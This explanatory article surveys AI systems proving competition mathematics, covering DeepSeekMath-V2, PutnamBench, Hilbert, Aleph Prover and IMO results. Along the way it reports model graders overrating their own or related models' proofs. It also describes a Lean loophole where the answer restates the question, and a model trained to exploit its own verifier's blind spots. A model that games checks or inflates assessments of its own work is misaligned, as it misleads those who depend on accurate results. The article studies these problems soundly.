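Here s is the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ is the writer's own mark, and m is the rating of the self-assessment. If the proof is worthless (s = 0), a writer that gives itself full marks (s′ = 1) gets a reward of 0, while one that gives itself 0 and explains the failure well (s′ = 0 and m = 1) gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The writer therefore does best by finding and repairing its errors, and it gains something from reporting those it can't repair. This addresses the false confidence that Petrov and colleagues had observed.

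As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed more difficult examples to learn from. The team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to discard false alarms. If enough of the confirmed reports supported the lowest mark, the proof got that mark, and if no reported error survived this check, it got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, people marked no proofs. Shao and colleagues say that in spot checks, the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgement.

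For the hardest contest problems, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the critical reports from these checks and wrote a new version for every pair, producing 512 new proofs. This continued until one proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds.

### What 118 out of 120 means

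With this method, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved 11 of the 12 problems of the 2024 Putnam completely and the other with minor errors, scoring 118 out of 120. The best student scored 90. DeepSeek's proofs were graded by "mathematical experts" it doesn't name, rather than by the official Putnam graders. The problems had been public for almost a year, and the method had no time limit comparable to the exam's. The score shows that the system can write nearly complete proofs for a whole Putnam paper, but not that it would have beaten every student in the actual exam.

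The official marking of the 2025 exam provides a partial check on the 2024 result. The DeepSeekMath-V2 framework, running a newer DeepSeek model, scored 86% on the new problems, while the original system had scored 98% on the 2024 exam. The best students scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, so the 2025 exam was probably not harder. The lower AI score could come from stricter grading, unseen problems or the change of model, and these two results are not enough to tell which. The 86% is the better estimate of how such a system would do on a new exam.

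DeepSeek also tested DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems from the Google DeepMind team behind that lab's gold-level IMO system. The basic half has problems up to medium IMO difficulty, and the advanced half imitates complete IMO papers. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. No other model in the comparison scored above 89.0% on the basic half, but Google's Gemini Deep Think scored higher on the advanced half, with 65.7%.

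DeepSeek's own experts marked its model according to the benchmark's guidelines, while the scores for the other models came from Google DeepMind's paper. The difference on the advanced half is little more than one problem in 30, so slightly stricter or more generous marking could have reversed the order. The fall from 99.0% to 61.9% is much too large to be explained by differences in marking. Hard olympiad problems were difficult for the system even with a great deal of computation.

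### Can models replace human graders?

In 2025, AI models mostly could not grade proofs reliably. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking, and asked them to grade the USAMO proofs. Claude 3.7 and o3-mini gave far too many points for unjustified reasoning. When o3-mini marked its own proofs, it gave them 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges had given them 0.9.

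The third grader, o4-mini, gave scores closer to those of the human judges. On average, it scored OpenAI's models 8.5 points higher than the judges had, and the other models 2.8 points higher. This gap looks like bias towards models from its own developer. It may also reflect a bias towards clear writing, because the judges found the OpenAI models' solutions unusually clear.

By 2026 the best model graders had improved considerably. For that year's USAMO, MathArena used a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. One model first rewrote all the proofs in a standard format, so that style would matter less. If the three marks were close, the lowest counted, because model graders tend to be generous. Otherwise the graders were given one another's reasons and marked again. People then reviewed every solution.

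| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Marked by GPT-5.4 | Marked by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Marked by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4's proofs are an easy test for the graders, since giving every proof full marks would have overstated the score by less than 5 percentage points. All three graders look accurate on them, but the weaker proofs are more informative. Gemini scored Claude's proofs 19 points too high and its own 11 points too high, so its main fault seems to be leniency rather than favoring its own proofs. GPT-5.4 stayed within a point of the reviewed score for all three models, as did the jury as a whole.

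The agreement is still somewhat inflated, because the human reviewers could read the models' explanations before deciding, so their marks weren't independent. For the two geometry problems, which many models had solved with pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had already found every error. If all three models on the jury missed the same mistake, the reviewers would probably have missed it too. Gemini drafted the marking schemes, but the team had to revise most of them heavily, and small faults in the wording often misled the graders.

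Human marking also varies in reliability. The online post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes company representatives at an IMO closing party asking coordinators, who settle the marks, to assess AI solutions on the spot. A quick opinion from one coordinator is much less reliable than an official mark, which depends on a confidential scheme and discussion among coordinators.

Grading by a model is least reliable when the model being graded was trained to score well with the same grader. DeepSeek compared DeepSeekMath-V2 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of its own and reported that its model scored highest in every category, but it graded the proofs with its own verifier. Training had rewarded DeepSeekMath-V2 for proofs that this verifier scored highly, including any with errors the verifier regularly missed, and the other two models had no such advantage. Formal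 benchmarks such as PutnamBench avoid this problem because Lean checks the proofs.

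## How did machine-checked Putnam problems go from almost none solved to all?

PutnamBench is a collection of past Putnam problems that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin translated by hand into the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Coq. A system gets credit for a problem only if the language's checker accepts its proof. When the benchmark came out in July 2024, the systems tested in Lean could prove one of its 640 problems. In August 2026, a commercial system called Aleph Prover completed the set, which had grown to 672.

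Over those two years, developers largely moved from sampling many whole proofs from a model, in the hope that one would compile, to building agent frameworks. These frameworks plan a proof in prose, split it into lemmas (smaller claims that together prove the result), and use Lean's error messages to repair each piece. The models also improved, and the budget for a single problem grew from ten attempts to more than a thousand dollars.

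### From exam question to Lean statement

Two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the formal statements in *PutnamBench* over several months (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Each statement took about 25 minutes per language, and a second person spent another ten minutes checking it. The problems come from exams since 1962. Few are about geometry or probability, because the proof languages' libraries covered little of either.

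One of the easiest problems is B1 of 1988. It asks for a proof that any product ab, where a and b are integers of at least 2, can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive integers. Slightly rearranged, the Lean statement is:

```
theorem putnam_1988_b1 :
  ∀ a b : ℤ, a ≥ 2 ∧ b ≥ 2 →
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      x * y + y * z + z * x + 1 = a * b
```

Here ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and ℤ is the set of integers. The problem needs only one idea, which is to choose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. Then

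xy + xz + yz + 1 = (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab.

OpenAI's GPT-4o found this choice, and Lean's automatic commands for arithmetic did the rest. The proof is nine short lines.

Roughly 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. Problem B5 from 2008, for example, is to find all continuously differentiable functions f such that, for every rational number q, f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q. The answer is the functions x + n and −x + n for integers n. PutnamBench stores such answers separately from the theorem, so it can either give a system the correct answer to prove or require it to find the answer too. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that finding the answer can be most of the difficulty. In their own tests, they supplied the answers.

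The harder version has a loophole that Lean alone can't close. If a problem asks whether a claim P is true, the Lean statement is "P if and only if the answer", with the answer left blank. In *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, 2024), the discussion thread that announced the benchmark to Lean users, Adam Topaz pointed out that a program could put P itself in the blank. Lean would accept the proof because "P if and only if P" is trivially true. He used the same trick to get a valid Lean proof about the Riemann hypothesis, which is unsolved. The organisers therefore need a rule about what counts as an answer, such as allowing only "true" or "false" for these problems.

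### The limits of sampling whole proofs

Tsoukalas and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each Lean problem, and it solved only problem B1 from 1988. COPRA, an early agent framework, also solved only that problem. Across all three languages, the methods they tried solved six different problems in total. The researchers thought provers could combine familiar steps but often failed to invent lemmas or use theorems already in the libraries.

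One way to raise a score is to take more samples. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 1% chance of at least one proof and 1,024 attempts give 64%. But the chance per attempt can be extremely small for long proofs. Suppose a proof consists of 20 lemmas and a model has an even chance of proving each one. The model then proves the whole theorem in about one of every million attempts. If Lean can check each lemma separately, the model needs two attempts per lemma on average, or about 40 in all. Splitting a proof can therefore help a lot, although real lemmas aren't equally difficult and a person or model has to find the right 20.

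In March 2025, the best system on the leaderboard was Self-play Theorem Prover, a model trained on Lean proofs, which had solved eight of 657 problems with thousands of attempts at each. Tsoukalas also reported single attempts by four general-purpose models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which solved a problem. Their proofs often looked right but didn't compile, and some of the models confused the current version of Lean with the previous one. He expected that a system that could revise its proofs after reading Lean's errors might take first place, and he thought better search of Mathlib would matter too.

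The results since then are as follows, dated by publication.

| Date | System | Problems solved | Size of the Lean set | Reported budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 | 640 | 10 attempts |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 657 | 1,024 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 331 | 657 | "medium" setting |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 644 | 184 attempts, with self-correction |
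| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 | 660 | repeated runs, total not tracked |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 (ByteDance) | 581 | 672 | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 | 672 | $100, then $300 more |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 | 672 | up to $1,000 more |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 | 672 | up to $500 more |

All of these figures except Seed-Prover's match the official leaderboard as of January 2026, which *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces. Seed-Prover has 329 solutions on the leaderboard and 331 in the Hilbert paper. The size of the set changed because volunteers added problems and the maintainers included each new exam, but this has little effect on the trend. For example, Hilbert's 462 solutions are 70% of the 660 problems it was tested on and 69% of the current 672.

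The leaderboard also has some evidence that feedback from Lean helps. GPT-5 solved 28 problems with one attempt at each and up to ten tool calls per attempt. Ax-Prover, which also made one attempt at each problem but averaged about 100 tool calls, solved 91, slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2 solved with 184 attempts. These systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, but it does show that one attempt can now involve a lot of work. In a January 2026 discussion among Lean users, including Xue (2026), one participant argued that the k in pass@k is no longer well defined once a model can compile, read errors and try again as it likes.

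### How Hilbert builds a proof

By the middle of 2025, general-purpose models could do much more mathematics in prose than in Lean. In *Hilbert*, Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which human graders found that such models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench problems in prose. The best publicly available Lean prover solved 13%. The Hilbert team, from Apple and the University of California San Diego, built the system to combine the two kinds of model.

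Hilbert has four parts. A general-purpose model, which Varambally and colleagues call the reasoner, plans the proof. The best version of Hilbert uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. A smaller model trained on Lean, usually Goedel-Prover-V2, writes short formal proofs. A search engine finds relevant theorems in Mathlib, and Lean checks the proofs.

The Lean-trained model first tries the whole problem four times. If that fails, the reasoner searches Mathlib and writes a detailed proof in prose. It then turns this proof into a Lean sketch, in which each intermediate claim has the keyword "sorry" where its proof should be. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder, so it can check that the main theorem follows from the claims before they are proved. If the sketch doesn't compile, the reasoner uses the error messages to correct it.

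Hilbert next treats each claim as a small theorem. The Lean-trained model gets four attempts to prove it. If none works, the reasoner judges whether the claim is true, because a model could keep trying to prove a false one indefinitely. Some claims are true on paper but false in Lean, which evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, for instance. If the claim is faulty, Hilbert returns to the sketch. If it is sound, the reasoner writes a short proof and revises it using Lean's error messages. It gives up on a failed proof longer than 30 lines, because the length suggests that the claim needs splitting again. Hilbert then repeats the whole procedure on that claim, up to five levels deep.

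A problem from a 2002 American school contest shows what this achieves. It concerns a positive integer n for which 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer, and the Lean theorem states that n must be 42. One of the largest Lean-trained models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 671 billion parameters, had failed on it more than 8,000 times. Hilbert solved it with a single round of splitting, into claims that amount to the following:

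1. The sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n).
2. Since the sum is an integer, 42n divides 41n + 42, so 41n + 42 = k·42n for some k.
3. The only possible k is 1. It can't be 0, because the left side is positive, and k ≥ 2 would require 84n ≤ 41n + 42, or 43n ≤ 42.

With k = 1, the equation becomes 41n + 42 = 42n, so n = 42. The longest part of the Lean proof is the second claim, which a student would write down without comment. Lean expresses "the sum is an integer" as "the fraction has denominator 1", and deriving a statement about divisibility from that takes dozens of lines.

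### Which parts of Hilbert mattered most?

On PutnamBench, Varambally and colleagues tested only one change, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The number of solved problems fell from 462 to 88. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 without any framework, so splitting proofs added almost nothing when the model doing the splitting was too weak.

They carried out the other comparisons on miniF2F, a benchmark of easier school-contest problems, where Hilbert failed on only two of 244.

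| Version of the system | Solved on miniF2F |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, 4 attempts | 74.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, 8,192 attempts | 92.2% |
| Full Hilbert | 99.2% |
| Hilbert without the Mathlib search | 97.9% |
| Hilbert with a weaker Lean-trained model | 98.4% |
| Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Flash as reasoner | 94.7% |
| Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b as reasoner | 90.8% |

Extra computation explains only part of the gain from splitting. Hilbert solved problems that 8,192 direct attempts had not, and its successful proofs took about 230 model calls on average, though the hardest took about 11,300. Two levels of splitting were enough for 98.4%. Using a weaker reasoner hurt results much more than using a weaker Lean-trained model, even though the weaker Lean model solved only 61% of the problems by itself.

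Without the Mathlib search, the system solved only three fewer problems, but the reasoner's average output on problems that needed splitting rose from 2.3 to 4.0 million tokens (word fragments). The search may matter more on PutnamBench, where the problems draw on university mathematics. MiniF2F is too easy to test this, because the full system already solved nearly all of its problems.

The failures on PutnamBench also suggest that the reasoner matters. With gpt-oss-120b, 87% of failures occurred before the system had a usable sketch. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 27% did, and the most common failure, at 45%, was not finishing the Lean proof of a small claim. A stronger model or more attempts would presumably help with both problems.

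Retries account for part of Hilbert's score. The 462 solutions came from repeated runs, and the researchers didn't record the total computation used. When they ran the system again with one attempt per problem, it solved 55.9%, or about 369 problems. Successful proofs on PutnamBench took about 5,350 model calls on average, but the median was 817, so a few hard problems took most of the computation. The proofs were also long, averaging 1,454 lines, and the longest had more than 15,000.

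### Aleph Prover and the last 210 problems

Logical Intelligence built Aleph Prover to verify software and has not released it to the public. The company's report, *Aleph prover*, says the system solved 500 of 660 problems in its first run, more than Hilbert had solved, with a spending limit of $100 per problem.

Aleph solved the remaining problems with larger budgets. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) describes a second run on the 160 unsolved problems and the 12 from the new exam, with a $300 limit and more use of expensive models. Aleph solved 137 of these 172. A third run, with a $1,000 limit, solved 31 of the remaining 35, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). The company then allowed up to $500 more on each of the last four, and Aleph solved them too.

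Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the August report on the full score, gives an average cost of $73.98 per solved problem and an average time of 6 hours 9 minutes. Costs ranged from $0.09 to $1,468.74, and times from two and a half minutes to almost three days. The average proof has 924 lines and 18 lemmas or theorems and required about 2,500 calls to Lean.

The cost per problem rose quickly as the work went on. The company's totals work out to about $23 each for the first 500 problems, $168 each for the next 137 and $349 each for the next 31. The last four added about $4,300, bringing the total to just under $50,000. These amounts include failed runs, except for earlier attempts at problems whose statements Logical Intelligence later corrected.

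In its December and January reports, the company said its score came from "a single attempt per problem". That description is generous, because the company launched the hardest problems several times and one proof involved more than 37,000 calls to Lean. The August wording, that it launched each problem once per run, is more accurate.

By the end of September 2026, Humanfia, a system from NEAR AI and one from Forall had joined Aleph in reporting 672 out of 672 with the answers supplied, according to the leaderboard recorded in *Numina Fuse* (2026). Midas Prover had reported 672 without them. The leaderboard now has separate tracks for proving with and without supplied answers, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). If Midas Prover's result is sound, a system no longer needs the answers to get a full score, though this depends on how strictly the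 organisers check that an answer is more than the question restated.

### Faulty statements

While working on the proofs, Aleph found 28 Lean statements, about 4% of the set, that didn't match the English problems. It had access to both versions and proposed corrections. Logical Intelligence employees checked each correction, and the PutnamBench maintainers accepted them all.

Lean users had been finding such errors since the benchmark's first day. David Renshaw noticed one in the statement of 2008 B5, the example in the team's paper. The statement gave the meaning of a named condition only as a default value. In Lean, a default doesn't restrict anything, so the theorem had to hold for every possible meaning of the condition, which it doesn't. Eric Wieser found a problem whose statement used volume to measure the area of a triangle in space, which made the area zero. Tsoukalas had warned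 in his announcement that the benchmark was probably imperfect and asked the community to help correct it.

These corrections make the scores of different years slightly less comparable. A system can't prove a false statement, so some of the problems that Hilbert and earlier provers failed on may have been impossible to prove. But even if Hilbert failed on all 28 for this reason, its score would have been at most 490 without the errors, still far below Aleph's.

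Errors that make a problem easier are more worrying, because a quick success doesn't give people a reason to look at the statement, as a failure to prove a false one does. Some of the 672 accepted proofs may therefore prove something simpler than the exam question. Joseph Myers, another participant in the launch discussion, said it was hard to be confident in a formal statement until someone had formalised a solution. Now that solutions to every problem exist, a mathematician could look for suspiciously short ones (Aleph's shortest is seven lines).

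The Lean set also leaves out about one in eight of the 768 problems on the exams from 1962 to 2025, counting 12 a year. The missing problems are probably more awkward to state in Lean than the average, and a full score on PutnamBench doesn't show whether AI can solve them.

### Old problems and unequal budgets

Tsoukalas and colleagues argued in 2024 that direct contamination was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of these problems. They asked entrants not to publish any, a request repeated in the PutnamBench instructions. The argument was reasonable for a model that had to write Lean from scratch, but it is weaker for a system like Hilbert, which first writes a prose proof. If the model has memorized a published solution, the system only has to translate it into Lean, which the Putnam exam doesn't test.

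*Beyond the Library* (2026) tested its own agent on 32 randomly chosen Putnam problems with internet access turned off, so that it couldn't look up existing proofs. Logical Intelligence's reports don't mention whether Aleph could search the web. The results on the 672 problems can't show how much the models relied on memory. But *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the new 2025 exam, so memory is unlikely to explain everything.

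Logical Intelligence sent its proofs to the PutnamBench maintainers for verification, but no outsider has checked the costs and times, which are the company's own figures. The company also adjusted its system between runs, though it describes a general change in which models to use, not hints for particular problems. The leaderboard is supposed to include only results with a publication that explains the general method, according to UT Austin's *PutnamBench* project page. Logical Intelligence's reports give detailed statistics but hardly explain how Aleph works, so readers cannot tell which of its parts made the difference, whereas Varambally and colleagues could identify this for Hilbert.

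Progress is hard to measure precisely because the budgets differ. GPT-4o's one solution came from ten attempts per problem, and nobody knows how many it would have solved with $1,000. Jason Rute, who also took part in the launch discussion, suggested plotting the share of problems solved against the computation used, because in his experience the share rises roughly with the logarithm of the time. If so, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of solutions until every problem is solved. Aleph's results fit this loosely, since the first $100 per problem produced 500 of its 672 solutions and all the later spending added 172.

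However, larger budgets can't be the main explanation. Self-play Theorem Prover solved eight problems with thousands of attempts at each, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved more than ten times as many with 184 attempts per problem. In March 2025, the best general-purpose models solved none when they had to write a proof in one go. Six months later, one of their successors had solved 462 by working with a Lean-trained model and the checker.

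Several systems have now solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, so the benchmark can distinguish the best provers only by cost, speed or whether they need to be given the answers. The Lean project's website has a newer leaderboard, lean-eval, for problems that are hard to formalise but usually have a known solution in prose. It checks submissions automatically and accepts new problems after review.

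## How did AI systems go from silver to full marks at the IMO?

The IMO sets new problems each July, whereas PutnamBench uses old ones, so a result from the week of the contest is far less likely to involve contamination. The best IMO score a developer reported rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and the maximum of 42 in 2026. The conditions also changed, so the three scores aren't directly comparable.

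| Year and system | Score out of 42 | Time | Input and human role | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google) | 28 | up to three days per problem | people translated the problems into formal languages | two mathematicians chosen in advance |
| 2025: Gemini Deep Think (Google) | 35 | 4.5-hour contest limit | official text, plus general hints written beforehand | IMO coordinators |
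| 2025: experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | two 4.5-hour sessions | official text, no reported help | three former medallists recruited by OpenAI |
| 2026: Celia (Huawei) and dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 each, by the companies' own account | a set limit of unreported length | no human help, according to Xiaohongshu | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |

### 2024: days of search in Lean

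Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO and AlphaProof for the other five. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof builds a Lean proof one tactic at a time. A tactic is a command that changes what is left to prove, for example by simplifying an equation or splitting a goal in two. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a search program uses both to choose which partial proofs to extend. The design comes from AlphaZero, Google's program for chess and Go, with tactics in place of moves.

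AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning: it attempted proofs, and the successful ones became training examples. Each tactic earned a reward of −1, so the shortest proofs scored best. When a tactic split a goal into parts, only the longest part counted. If the parts needed 5 and 9 more tactics, the total reward from before the split was

−1 + min(−5, −9) = −10,

whereas adding up both parts would have given −15. Two parts of 7 tactics each would give −8. AlphaProof therefore did best by splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

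Far too few problems were available in Lean to train AlphaProof. Google had a Gemini model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in many versions, which produced about 80 million statements. The translations were often wrong. In a test before the 2024 contest, the model translated 60% of 50 IMO problems correctly. AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving a wrong translation, because it was a precise mathematical statement. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's own AI chip) and the translation about 100,000.

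For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued training after receiving the problem. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could prove the original. Hubert and colleagues tested this method on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry. AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of ordinary search per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of extra training per problem, about a thousand times as much computation.

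Google froze AlphaProof's settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and after a day they still had no satisfactory version of problem 5. Human translation was a form of help, but the judges had accepted it because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the problems once it had them in Lean. As a side experiment, Google also ran its automatic translator, which translated problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly. AlphaProof solved exactly these three, using the human versions, so the human translators may not have been essential to its score.

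When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidates, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. This removed 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but just 7% of those to problem 6, which only five students had solved. AlphaProof still had to prove whichever answer it kept, and each of its three solutions took two to three days.

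AlphaGeometry 2 was much faster, solving Problem 4 in 19 seconds once the problem was in its formal language, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The system combines a language model, which proposes extra points and lines, with a program that works out their consequences. Problem 4 was to prove that two angles in a figure around a triangle ABC add up to 180°. The system added a point E on the line from B through the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle, chosen so that the angle AEB was 90°. This produced pairs of similar triangles, which gave the angle relations needed for the proof. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the formal language can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The system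 solved 84% of the full set, or nearly all the problems the language can express.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired that year's problem selection committee, judged the four solutions and gave each full marks. The total of 28 was one point below the gold cut-off. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. AlphaProof also did worst in combinatorics on past IMO problems, solving 20.3%, compared with over 70% in algebra and number theory. A student with the same four solutions could have reached gold with one point for partial progress on another problem, but a system that submits only finished Lean proofs has little chance of earning partial credit.

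### 2025: proofs in ordinary English

In 2025 Google entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a language model that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English. Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), reports that it solved problems 1 to 5 within the contest's time limit. Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before answering. Google had trained this version on extra material about theorem proving and gave it a collection of good solutions to other mathematics problems, and its instructions included general hints on IMO problems. The model had no tools or internet access, according to a blog post by Willison (2025) with the same title as Google's announcement.

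OpenAI's experimental model solved the same five problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led the work. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. Wei and his colleague Noam Brown stressed that OpenAI had used general-purpose methods rather than building a model for the IMO. However, Brown also said that OpenAI had spent months collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data.

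Neither model solved problem 6. According to Willison, six of the 630 contestants got full marks on it and another 55 got some points. OpenAI's model submitted nothing for it, and Wei said the model had recognised that it didn't have a correct solution. If so, it was less prone to false confidence than the models Petrov and colleagues tested a few months earlier.

Some companies continued to use Lean. In *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, an opinion article in Scientific American, the mathematician Emily Riehl mentions that the start-up Harmonic published formal proofs of five problems and that ByteDance solved four. According to Riehl, these systems needed specially written versions of the problems and days of computation, so the language models were clearly faster and more convenient.

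### The dispute over OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, at about 6 p.m. local time on Australia's east coast, where the contest took place. Harmonic said that the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to wait until 28 July, according to that week's news report *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Google published on Monday 21 July, after the IMO gave it permission. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that Google waited out of respect for the students.

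In a post quoted in the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Mikhail Samin said that OpenAI had announced its result before the closing ceremony, although the organisers had directly asked it not to publish immediately. He also cited a coordinator on problem 6, who said the jury and coordinators generally considered the early announcement "rude and inappropriate".

Brown replied that he had spoken to a member of the IMO Board before the announcement. He said the board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did, and that nobody had asked for a later date. He also said the IMO had contacted OpenAI about two months earlier about a contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and Brown said it was never invited to enter those.

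OpenAI was probably right about the ceremony. *IMO 2025* (sragavan99, 2025), a post by a volunteer grader who strongly disapproved of the announcement, says it came within an hour after the students received their medals. OpenAI broke no agreement about 28 July, since it hadn't taken part in the talks between the IMO and the other companies. But someone involved in those arrangements, whom Samin quotes anonymously, expected that OpenAI could have joined if it had contacted the IMO in advance. The grader's main complaint was that the announcement drew press coverage away from the students and that other companies hurried to publish as well, which doesn't depend on the exact hour.

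The dispute about grading matters more for the score itself, because both models had 35 points, exactly the gold cut-off, so losing one would have meant silver. Thang Luong, who led Google's work, argued that nobody could claim a gold-level result without using the IMO's own marking guidelines, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*. Joseph Myers, one of AlphaProof's judges, had written before the contest that a proper comparison with students required the official mark schemes. He thought companies should have arranged for coordinators to mark their proofs after the students' papers.

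These marking schemes take a lot of work. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, describes a team that first solved the problem and discussed possible solutions, and that needed most of a day to produce a first draft. OpenAI's graders were former contestants who knew how IMO marking works, but they presumably didn't have the confidential schemes.

A marking scheme matters most for incomplete proofs, because a complete and correct proof gets 7 points under any scheme. Both companies published their proofs. In the comments on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a reader who looked at both companies' solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 thought they would most likely all get full marks. OpenAI's proofs were harder to read, with clipped sentences and a lot of repetition, but this doesn't make them wrong. OpenAI's score of 35 is therefore plausible, although the company chose the graders.

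Google's claim of official grading also drew objections. sragavan99 calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because a few coordinators' opinions aren't official marks. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, did publicly confirm Google's score of 35 and praise the clarity of its proofs, but Riehl quotes him as saying that the IMO couldn't validate the methods, including how much computation the companies used and whether people had helped. Luong and Lockhart's announcement ends with a similar caveat.

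The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mowshowitz's post, explains why test conditions matter by imagining a student team. The team leader gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions, lets them share ideas and submits only the best of their six attempts. If every attempt fails, the team quietly withdraws. Tao thinks students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these conditions. In 2024 Google disclosed that its system had extra time and translated questions. The 2025 proofs could be checked, but neither Google nor OpenAI said how many attempts its system made in parallel or how much computation it used. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, adds that neither explained why its system did so much better than earlier language models.

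### How much did the 2025 gold medals show?

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals gave little information about progress because the set of problems was unusual. It relies on difficulty ratings by Chen, who coaches the US team. An ordinary IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five were easy or medium and the last was extremely hard.

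| Problem | Chen's rating | Subject | What Google's and OpenAI's models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | combinatorics and geometry | solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | geometry | solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | 25 | number theory | solved it by the usual route |
| 4 | 15 | number theory | solved it by the usual route |
| 5 | 15 | algebra | solved it by the usual route |
| 6 | 50 | combinatorics | did not solve it |

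AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five at the 2025 IMO. Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 US olympiad, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether the new models had caught up with AlphaProof or overtaken it.

Problem 3 shows what Epoch AI means by a problem that yields to the obvious approach. A function f takes positive integers to positive integers, and for all a and b,

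f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a).

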